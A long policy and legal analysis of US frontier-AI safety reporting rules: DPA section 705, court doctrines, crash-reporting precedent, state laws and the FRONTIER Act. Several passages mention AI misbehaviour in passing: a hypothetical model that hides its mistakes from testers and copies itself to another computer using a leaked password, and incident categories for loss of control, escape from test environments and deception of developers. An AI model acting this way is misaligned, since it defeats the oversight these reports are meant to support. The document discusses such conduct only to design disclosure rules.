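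The text of Section 705 supports an ongoing requirement, since it mentions regulations and record-keeping, which normally continue over time. But Congress referred to "industry studies" when it clarified the section in 2003, and a study with no end starts to look like supervision. The January 2024 survey was therefore easier to defend than the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in September, and a court could have upheld the survey but struck down the reporting rule.

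### Whether a reporting duty is a major question

Even if a court decided that the words of section 705 could cover safety results, it might still require clearer authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" let it push the country's power plants away from coal. The Supreme Court rejected that claim under what it called the major questions doctrine.

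Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" if the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of its action give judges reason to doubt that Congress meant to allow it. Judges are more suspicious when an agency claims to find a new and transformative power in an old statute.

The Court has not specified how significant an action must be. The amounts in its past cases are the best guide available.

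| What the government claimed it could do | Scale |
|---|---|
| Suspend evictions during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
| Require vaccination or testing at work | 84 million people |
| Move power plants away from coal | Billions of dollars in compliance costs |
| Cancel student debt | $430 billion |
| Collect quarterly reports from AI developers | 5,000 hours of work a year |

The last row is BIS's estimate for all new respondents together, 5,000 hours a year. At $500 an hour, a generous rate for engineers and lawyers, that costs $2.5 million a year. The eviction case involved about $50 billion, 20,000 times as much. Ward, who admits he is oversimplifying, suggests that the Court might treat a program as major at about $50 billion.

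Mehra thinks the order might still have been economically significant, because companies would have to hire specialists and might release products later. But neither the order nor the BIS proposal required anyone to delay a release, and the hours of work BIS estimated would not require a large department of specialists.

Her point about politics is stronger. State legislators introduced 694 bills on AI in 2024 and enacted 80 of them, while Congress considered more than 120 and passed very few. When legislators are arguing over whether to regulate something, a court may suspect that the president is trying to get around them.

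Besides objecting to the cost of the reports, a good lawyer for the developer would argue that the government was reading a large new power into a law from 1950. If section 705 lets the president demand quarterly safety reports from AI developers, it might also let him demand them from drug companies, carmakers or banks, on almost any danger connected with homeland security.

The government could reply that Congress explicitly granted the power to require reports in section 705 and that BIS has used it for decades, sometimes on thousands of companies at once. A company that has filed its report is also free to release whatever it likes. This reply is probably enough to defend a reporting duty, but it would fail for a licence requirement. Mark and Scher, who favor government approval of new models, expect the major questions doctrine to require new legislation first.

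### The end of *Chevron* deference

Under a rule from the 1980s case *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. BIS published its proposal less than three months later, so it could not have expected a judge to accept its interpretation of the DPA just because it was reasonable.

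The change matters less for section 705 than for many other laws. In *Loper Bright* the Court recognized that Congress may give an agency discretion, for example by using the word "appropriate". Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would now decide independently what "national defense" and "administration" of the act mean, but would leave the president some discretion over which information is appropriate.

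Ward cites a law professor, Kristen Eichensehr, who expects the end of *Chevron* to have only modest effects in foreign relations, where judges have other reasons to give weight to the executive branch's views. He accepts her analysis but doubts that a court would treat a multibillion-dollar demand on an American company as a matter of foreign relations. The same doubt applies to a demand for an American developer's test results, although far less money is involved.

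### The 2026 tariff ruling

On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the power to "regulate … importation" during a national emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that this part of IEEPA contains nine verbs but does not mention tariffs or duties. The government could not identify a statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax, and no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century.

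The six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026), only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied it. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Three justices have applied the doctrine to a president's own decision and rejected an exception for emergency laws, but their reasoning does not bind lower courts. Mehra had written a year earlier only that it was "not inconceivable" that courts would apply the doctrine to executive orders. Whether the doctrine covers a president's own decisions matters less for AI reports, because the actual demand to companies would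 come from BIS, which is an agency.

The ruling means that a president relying on an old emergency statute should look for the specific power in its text, because even a real emergency does not create a power the statute leaves out. IEEPA expressly lets the president require reports on foreign transactions, so using that power should hold up in court. Requiring an American developer to pass a safety evaluation before it sells access abroad would be riskier, since the president would have to rely on the general power to regulate or prohibit exports. Roberts declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, beyond holding that it excludes tariffs.

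The ruling would help the government defend section 705 in two ways. First, the section names the power in dispute, saying that the president may obtain information and require reports. Second, it contains the kind of "sweeping, discretion-conferring language" that Roberts wrote IEEPA lacks. The majority relied on that difference to distinguish an older case, in which the Court had allowed fees on imported oil under a statute that let the president take such action "as he deems necessary".

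The ruling would also help a developer, because the majority treated the lack of any earlier example as strong evidence against the president. BIS could cite many surveys and its 1994 study of the AI industry, but no president before Biden had used section 705 to require continuing reports on the dangers of a commercial product.

### Free speech

A developer could also argue that the government was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. The strength of this argument depends on who would read the report.

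If the law required the developer to publish its results, the government would cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government may generally require a business to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

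The developer would cite *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required certain clinics for pregnant women, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. By analogy, a law could probably require a developer to publish its model's score on a named test. A law requiring the developer to announce that its model "could help terrorists" would be much harder to defend, because experts might disagree about whether that was true.

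Biden's order required neither, because the reports went to the government in confidence. Companies already file tax returns, accident reports and pollution records, and courts seldom see a free speech problem in such filings.

But confidentiality is not a complete defense. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms online, and it rarely used them to start investigations. The Court based its decision on the donors' freedom of association, which biological test results don't involve. The ruling still gives BIS a good reason to ask only for information it will use and to store the answers securely.

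A ban on publishing a model's weights would raise a much harder question. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but he needed a licence because the government classed such programs as munitions. As Mark and Scher recount, a federal district court agreed with him that the licence requirement restrained his speech. An appeals court also ruled for him but withdrew its opinion so that more judges could hear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, so the case set no binding precedent.

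The appeals court's reasoning concerned source code, the version of a program that programmers write and read. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which mean little to a human reader. Their inference is reasonable but untested. The order did not restrict publication, so the government would not have needed to win this argument to defend the reporting requirement.

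### Searches and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals against unreasonable searches, but it sets a low bar for official demands for records. The leading case is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had ordered salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order against fixing prices. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, holding it was enough that the agency had authority to make the inquiry, the demand was not too indefinite, and the information was reasonably relevant.

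Most of what BIS wanted from AI developers would pass this test if the DPA covered the subject. A request for the results of every biological test on a particular model is definite and relevant to preventing biological attacks. The item most vulnerable to challenge is the one BIS added in its proposal, which covered any other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. A large developer might have millions of messages and files about the reliability of its models. BIS could fix this by asking specific questions, as it planned to do after each company's first notice.

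Companies must also have a chance to object before they are punished. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that let the police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot and made it a crime to refuse, because it gave hotels no such chance. Because willful refusal of a DPA demand is a crime, a careful official would let the company challenge the demand in court before threatening to prosecute. Section 705 also mentions inspections of premises, but if BIS sent inspectors to a data center, the company could usually insist on a warrant.

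Trade secrets have separate protection under the Fifth Amendment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court held that a company's trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. The government can still collect them, and BIS promised confidentiality, so developers would have had little basis to refuse on this ground. They could have sought compensation if BIS later published their secrets. Biden's order also required developers to report who possessed a model's weights and how they were protected, but not to hand over the weights themselves, which were the most valuable secret.

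### An order that would have been easier to defend

Mehra recommends that a future order have a concrete connection to defense, focus on specific threats, and contain measures that meet tangible defense needs. She thinks a court would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

Some of her advice is worth following, but presenting the order as a response to foreign threats would bring little benefit and could exclude terrorists already in the United States. The DPA's definition of homeland security covers attacks inside the country, whoever carries them out. Roberts and the two justices who joined him also refused to relax the major questions doctrine for tariffs just because tariffs affect foreign affairs, though they left open how the doctrine applies to other powers.

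She also suggests that the president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks on defense networks. This goes further than anything Biden required, and the president would need a power other than section 705 to do it.

A safer order could have kept the reports and narrowed their purpose. Its main clause might have read:

> Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the Secretary of Commerce shall study for two years whether advanced AI models could assist terrorist attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure, and whether American developers can supply secure models for the national defense. The Secretary shall require developers to report the results of any tests they have run on these subjects, and their measures to prevent the theft of model weights.

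The rest of the order would set the compute threshold, promise confidentiality, and give companies time to object. Each change addresses an objection, but most also have a drawback.

| Change to Biden's order | Objection it answers | What the government would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Name section 705 and the defense programs that the reports serve | The reports do not help administer the DPA | Nothing |
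| Leave out bias, jobs and competition as reasons | The order is about general social harms | Little, since the reports never covered these subjects |
| Limit questions to weapons, cyberattacks and theft of weights | The demand is too broad or indefinite | Reports on self-replication and on dangers nobody has listed |
| End the study after two years unless the president renews it | Section 705 allows studies, not permanent supervision | Certainty that reports will continue |
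| Ask for test results and not for opinions about danger | The government is compelling speech | The developer's own judgment of the risk |

The limit on subjects would have been the most damaging change. Suppose a developer finds that its new model hides its mistakes from testers and tries to copy itself to another computer. Biden's temporary rule specifically covered tests for self-replication. Under the narrower order, the company would have to report the finding only if it counted as a cyberattack result. If the model had copied itself using a password a tester had left in a file, without exploiting any software flaw, the company could argue that there was no attack and report nothing.

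## Deciding what developers must disclose, and to whom

Lawmakers have to decide what developers should disclose, at what stage of a model's development or use, and to whom, because even a law that courts uphold can send information to people who can't use it.

### What each disclosure allows and exposes

If the developer whose new model may help amateurs make a pathogen shared its training plans with an official, the official would learn that a powerful model was coming, roughly how powerful it would be, and when to expect it. The official could then arrange for virologists to test the model and ask what tests the company had planned. A competitor could use the same plans to time its own release.

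The test results would show how much the model helps an attacker. An official could use them to press the company for better safeguards or to ask makers of synthetic DNA to watch for particular orders. But a detailed report would also show an attacker which steps the model explains well.

Incident reports describe what went wrong in practice, including failures nobody thought to test for. Officials can use them to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. But a report may lead to lawsuits and bad publicity, so a company has reason to define incidents narrowly.

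A description of the company's security would let government experts judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model's weights, but it would be just as useful to a service trying to steal them.

The usefulness of these disclosures depends on when they are made. Before training, a company can easily change its plans, but it has only forecasts to report. Before release, it has results and can still hold the model back, although its own staff may already be using it. The facts are clearest after harm has occurred. Learning about a problem then is acceptable if a chatbot gives bad tax advice, because the government can correct the problem before most users encounter it, but terrible if the problem involves a pathogen, because the first incident could be an epidemic.

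| Recipient | What it can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The government, in confidence | Compare companies, check results against classified intelligence, and use any legal powers it has | Someone steals or leaks the reports, or officials ignore a bad result and nobody finds out |
| An independent auditor | Examine records and question staff on the company's premises | The auditor wants to keep the client, and may learn the secrets of several competitors |
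| The public | Choose another product, criticize the tests, or press legislators to act | Attackers and competitors read the report too, so the company leaves out the useful parts |

Developers can disclose the same results to the government, an auditor and the public in different versions. For the pathogen tests, the government should get the full results, an auditor should see the underlying records, and the public should get the conclusion and a description of the method. Even this limited public version matters. The Commerce Department kept the findings of its January 2024 survey private, so outsiders could not judge whether the survey had been worth doing.

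### The 2023 debate

The debate in Congress began with a request for much more than disclosure. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. He also wanted audits by independent experts and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

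In September, the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit them. Developers would also have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. Researchers would get the data they needed to evaluate models, and the licensing body would run a public database that included serious incidents. The framework did not specify which test results should lead to a company losing its licence.

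Because the government knew little about frontier AI development, several researchers proposed ways for it to learn more. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. They treated licensing as one possible way to enforce standards, which still had to be written. Later that year, Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere concluded that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing would each run into technical and institutional problems. Their recommendations included a system for reporting adverse events.

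It makes sense to require reporting before licensing, because an agency that licensed models in 2023 would have had to choose a passing score before seeing the test results. But this order works only if nothing terrible happens while the agency is learning. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned the subcommittee in September that transparency was a half-measure unless lawmakers also limited what companies could do. His warning applies to the pathogen example, where disclosure alone would not stop the release.

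### Objections from industry and open-source groups

The most common complaint was that reporting would be too burdensome. After Biden signed his order, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a group of investors and company founders wrote to him that small companies could not cope with reporting rules designed for large ones. The best reply is that the general threshold of 10^26 operations spared small companies, and BIS expected little work even from the large ones. The complaint would be stronger if training got cheaper and the government kept the same threshold.

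Some people also feared that established developers would use regulation to keep out competitors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry and would be hard to enforce as the cost of training fell. The concern about concentration is a good argument against licensing, because a newcomer has to wait for permission while established rivals sell their products, but it is weaker against disclosure, which delays nobody. Compulsory audits fall in between, because a small company pays nearly as much for one as a large company does.

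Open-source developers had a further objection. A joint statement that Mozilla organized in October 2023 argued that public access and scrutiny make AI safer, and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power. Outside researchers do find flaws in published models, but a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has published them, so there is more reason to show someone the test results before release. Incident reporting is harder to apply here because the developer may never learn what people do with a model they have downloaded, so a fair law would require it to report only the incidents it knows about.

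Companies also worried about their secrets. In March 2023 OpenAI declined to publish GPT-4's size, training data, computing power or training methods, citing both competition and safety. Confidential reporting, like that under the DPA, addresses much of this concern, but secrets can also be stolen from governments. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office. An agency can reduce the risk by collecting only conclusions and inspecting the sensitive details at the company's offices.

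Finally, the tests were immature. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate in July 2023 that models should pass safety tests before release, but that the science of testing was in its infancy. In October, Anthropic reported that small formatting changes, such as labelling an answer (1) instead of (A), could move a model's score on a popular multiple-choice test by about 5 percent. If a law set a pass mark on such a test, formatting would sometimes determine whether a model passed. Requiring companies to report their tests and methods would avoid this problem and give researchers the results they need to improve the tests.

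### What crash reports taught the highway safety agency

The federal government had recently required incident reports for another kind of AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA needed no new statute because it already had the power to demand information from manufacturers.

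A company had to report a crash if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. For the most serious crashes, including those with a death, a hospital visit or an inflated air bag, it had one day after learning of the crash to file a report and ten days to update it. Companies testing or running automated driving systems also had to report lesser crashes every month. NHTSA published the reports but let companies ask it to withhold the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was driving in conditions the system was designed for.

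The first results came out in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 and Honda for 90. Waymo had the most crashes involving automated driving, with 62.

These totals are weak evidence of whose cars were safest. NHTSA did not collect the number of miles each system had driven, so a company could top the list because its customers used the system most. Companies also learned about crashes in different ways. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often relied on customers to complain. Suppose two companies each have 200 crashes. The first detects all of them and reports 200, while the second hears about one in ten and reports 20. The public then wrongly concludes that the first company's cars are more dangerous.

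A count of AI incidents would mislead in the same way, because a developer that records everything its models do will find more misbehavior than one that checks occasionally. An agency that ranks developers by incident count therefore gives them a reason to stop looking. It would do better to require each company to report how much its models were used and how it monitors them, and to publish no ranking until it has that information.

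Individual reports were more useful than the totals. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Four crashes would barely change the totals, but an engineer reading the reports could see a common cause. NHTSA could also act on its findings because it has the power to order recalls.

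NHTSA also received misleading reports under the order from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that operated robotaxis. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's initial reports left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a criminal case over the false report, a $500,000 fine.

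The injured woman, emergency workers and video from the car could contradict Cruise's account of its crash. When a model misbehaves on a developer's own servers, there may be no witness outside the company, so a reporting law for AI needs audits or whistleblower protections more than the crash-reporting order did.

### Three state laws

States acted before Congress. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers.

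New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, imposes similar duties from January 2027. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three texts with a draft federal bill while Illinois's SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature. By September 2026, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) listed SB 315 among the states' frontier safety laws.

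### OpenAI's call for compulsory testing

Three years after Altman asked for licences, OpenAI made a milder proposal. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, praises the three states' texts for sharing common requirements and asks Congress to build a national law on them. The law would also require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and equipment.

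CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would decide, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. The statute would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

This would still be a large improvement on the agreements of 2024 and 2026, which a developer can decline to sign. It would also stop a company from avoiding bad results by not testing, because the government would run the test. In the pathogen example, officials would have their own results before release, and the company would have to explain publicly why it went ahead.

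The deadline is the weak point. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If five companies submitted models in the same month and CAISI could test only two, the other three could release theirs untested. Congress would control how often that happened by setting CAISI's budget. A House draft released two days after OpenAI's proposal would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports.

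Testing could also turn into a licensing system, in which companies need permission to release models, even if the government starts with no power to block a release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, makes this point in comments quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Ball thinks this is unlikely with a civilian agency that does mostly unclassified work. He sees more danger in the classified process that Trump set up under Executive Order 14409, since a company cannot easily contest a judgment whose basis is secret.

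OpenAI has its own interests here. It also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and a developer with a large staff can handle a CAISI evaluation more easily than a newcomer. These interests are a reason to read the details closely, but they don't make compulsory testing a bad idea. Blumenthal and Hawley, who are not known for favoring technology companies, introduced a bill in 2025 that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

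### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It relies on published reports, confidential reports and private inspectors rather than a compulsory government test before release, and its duties increase with a company's size.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
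|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an annual auditor; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
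| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Give a licensed verifier continuing access; receive its assessment at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether that framework is good enough. The verifier sends its assessment to the company and a new under secretary of commerce at the same time, so the company cannot suppress it.

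The bill also supplies the standard that the AI RMF lacks. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The standard has no upper limit on risk. In the invented example used earlier, a model that added 100 expected deaths a year could still pass if the verifier thought it would save 200 lives through better medicine. Estimates of both numbers would be very uncertain, and the company would know far more than the verifier about the benefits.

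Suppose the pathogen model belongs to a very large developer whose last assessment was favorable. If the developer's verifier decides that the new model makes that assessment invalid, the verifier has seven days to tell the under secretary. The developer then has 21 days to submit its response, along with the verifier's opinion of that response. An official would have both documents within 28 days of the verifier's decision, but could not count on getting the results within 60 days under the DPA.

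The official's department could also stop the release, a power that section 705 does not grant. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring ten years in prison.

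Outside such an emergency, the government has few options. A company must describe how it plans to respond to its verifier's recommendations, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers and strongly supports the bill, wants Congress to add ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Another gap could let smaller developers publish no test results. Their public reports have to include risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework", but only large developers have to write a framework. A well-funded startup with a frontier model and less than $50 million in revenue could have no framework and therefore no test results to publish.

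Incident reporting is broader. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its own developer. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk. The commentary takes "loss of control" to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a case of that kind from the same week as a reason for the bill. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a company might argue that it never lost control because it could have shut the model down at any time. Such disputes can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed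 a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### Which objections remain

The later laws largely address the concern that reporting would crush small companies. California and New York reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act counts spending as well. The FRONTIER Act may go too far in this direction, because the under secretary could raise its thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

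Large companies still complain about burden, but they now object to different things. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Others object mainly to having many sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws of all kinds, so it is almost no use to Congress for judging the cost of reporting a pathogen test.

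The FRONTIER Act lets a company black out trade secrets, security details and dangerous information in its public reports, as long as it explains why and sends the under secretary a complete copy. This is better than the 2023 commitments, under which companies could withhold such details from everyone. But the bill expressly exempts only the verifiers' reports and related material from public records requests, so companies would have to rely on the general exemption for trade secrets to protect the complete copies of their other reports. Any state attorney general could also sign up to receive incident reports, which might give foreign intelligence services 50 more offices to target.

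The strongest remaining objection is that the tests are immature. The bill lets verifiers propose and improve their own methods instead of writing a test into law. But the under secretary can license a verifier only after finding that every part of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable safety, and in late 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on how to measure whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. An honest under secretary might be unable to make that finding for any verifier. Very large developers would then have no duty to hire one, because that duty begins only after the first licence is granted. A more lenient under secretary might license several verifiers with weak methods, and developers could hire the least demanding.

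### Where the bill stood in December 2026

LegiScan's record for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two House committees on the day the bill was introduced. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined AI package might be ready for a vote in December.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This could preserve stronger safeguards in California, but industry would lose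 much of what it hoped to gain from a federal law. Someone would also have to decide which law was more protective if, for example, a state required faster incident reports but no audits.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president.

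## Keeping the requirement in force

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He revoked 77 other orders and memoranda in the same document. A new president can revoke an executive order at once, without publishing a draft, taking comments or asking Congress.

A reporting requirement is harder to remove if an agency has put it in a final rule, and harder still if Congress has written it into a statute. But a final rule issued under the DPA still depends on Congress continuing to renew the act.

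### What the revocation ended

The revocation could not undo the answers companies had already given to the January 2024 survey. It also did not excuse a company that had refused to answer or lied, because BIS had made its demand under the DPA, which was still in force.

The proposed rule on quarterly reports was easier to stop. It was not yet binding, so no company ever had to report to BIS under it, and the new administration could end it by not finalizing it. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed another order directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. If the reporting rule had been final, it would have been an obvious candidate.

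The Commerce Department does not appear to have said publicly whether it still holds the information that companies had already submitted, or whether anyone uses it. Section 705 does not require the government to return or destroy what it collects, and federal agencies generally cannot destroy records without approval from the National Archives. The companies' answers are therefore most likely still in BIS's files, though they become less useful each year as developers replace the models they describe. Section 705's confidentiality rule protects the information itself, so it continued to apply after Trump revoked the order.

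Trump left BIS's underlying power in place. That power came from the DPA and from Obama's 2012 order delegating it, which the Congressional Research Service still described as current in August 2026. BIS could therefore have sent the same developers a new survey on 21 January 2025. But the revocation removed the instruction to survey them and any sign that the president wanted the answers. Under these conditions, an official who wants safety results from a developer has the legal authority but needs a secretary of commerce willing to use it.

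### How much a final rule would have helped

If BIS had finished its rule in December 2024, revoking the order would not have repealed the rule, because it would also have rested on the DPA. BIS would have had to issue a second rule to remove the first.

The Administrative Procedure Act sets the steps for repealing most federal regulations. The Defense Production Act exempts its own regulations from much of that act but has a shorter procedure, under which the agency normally publishes a draft and takes comments for at least 30 days. The agency also needs to give sensible reasons. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts because the highway safety agency had not adequately explained its decision.

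This procedure would have protected the reporting rule less than it protected air bags, because a court examines an agency's reasons only when someone harmed by the decision sues. Insurance companies sued over air bags because they expected to pay for the injuries. The companies that had to file the AI reports would have welcomed an end to the requirement. Researchers and safety groups would have lost no information, because the reports would have gone to BIS in confidence.

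BIS could also have left the rule in place and stopped enforcing it, as it did with the rule on exports of chips and model weights in May 2025, eighteen months before the formal repeal. An unenforced rule still has some value, because a later administration can resume enforcement without drafting a new one.

Congress could have removed the rule faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Act lets both chambers reject a recent regulation by simple majority, and the agency may then not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless a new law allows it. Rules finished in an administration's last months are vulnerable because the next Congress gets a new period to review them. BIS did not publish its proposal until September 2024, so the new Republican majorities could have rejected any final version in 2025. A rejection would have left advocates of reporting worse off than the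 revocation did, because a future administration would have needed a new law before issuing a similar rule. To avoid this risk, BIS would have needed to finish the rule by about the summer of 2024, some nine months after Biden signed the order.

A statute is harder to remove than a rule, because repealing it takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. But a president can still weaken a statute by how he carries it out. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an administration could postpone the duty to hire a verifier by never licensing one.

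### The DPA's expiry date

The DPA has had an expiry clause since Congress passed it in 1950. Under section 717, parts of the act, including section 705, end on a set date unless Congress renews them. When Biden signed his order, that date was 30 September 2025, nearly two years away.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), four provisions are not subject to the clause. They are:

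- section 104, which limits wage and price controls
- section 707, which protects companies from liability for obeying a rule or order under the act, even if a court later finds it invalid
- section 708, on voluntary agreements among companies
- section 721, on foreign investment in American businesses

If the rest of the act expired, two developers with a government-approved agreement to delay their models would therefore keep their antitrust defense, but the government could no longer compel either of them to report what its model could do. The act is not entirely consistent, because section 708 depends on the definition of "national defense", which is among the parts that expire.

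Congress missed the deadline in 2025, and the expiring powers lapsed for six weeks from the end of September. Trump signed a funding law on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law renewed the powers only to 30 January 2026, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026.

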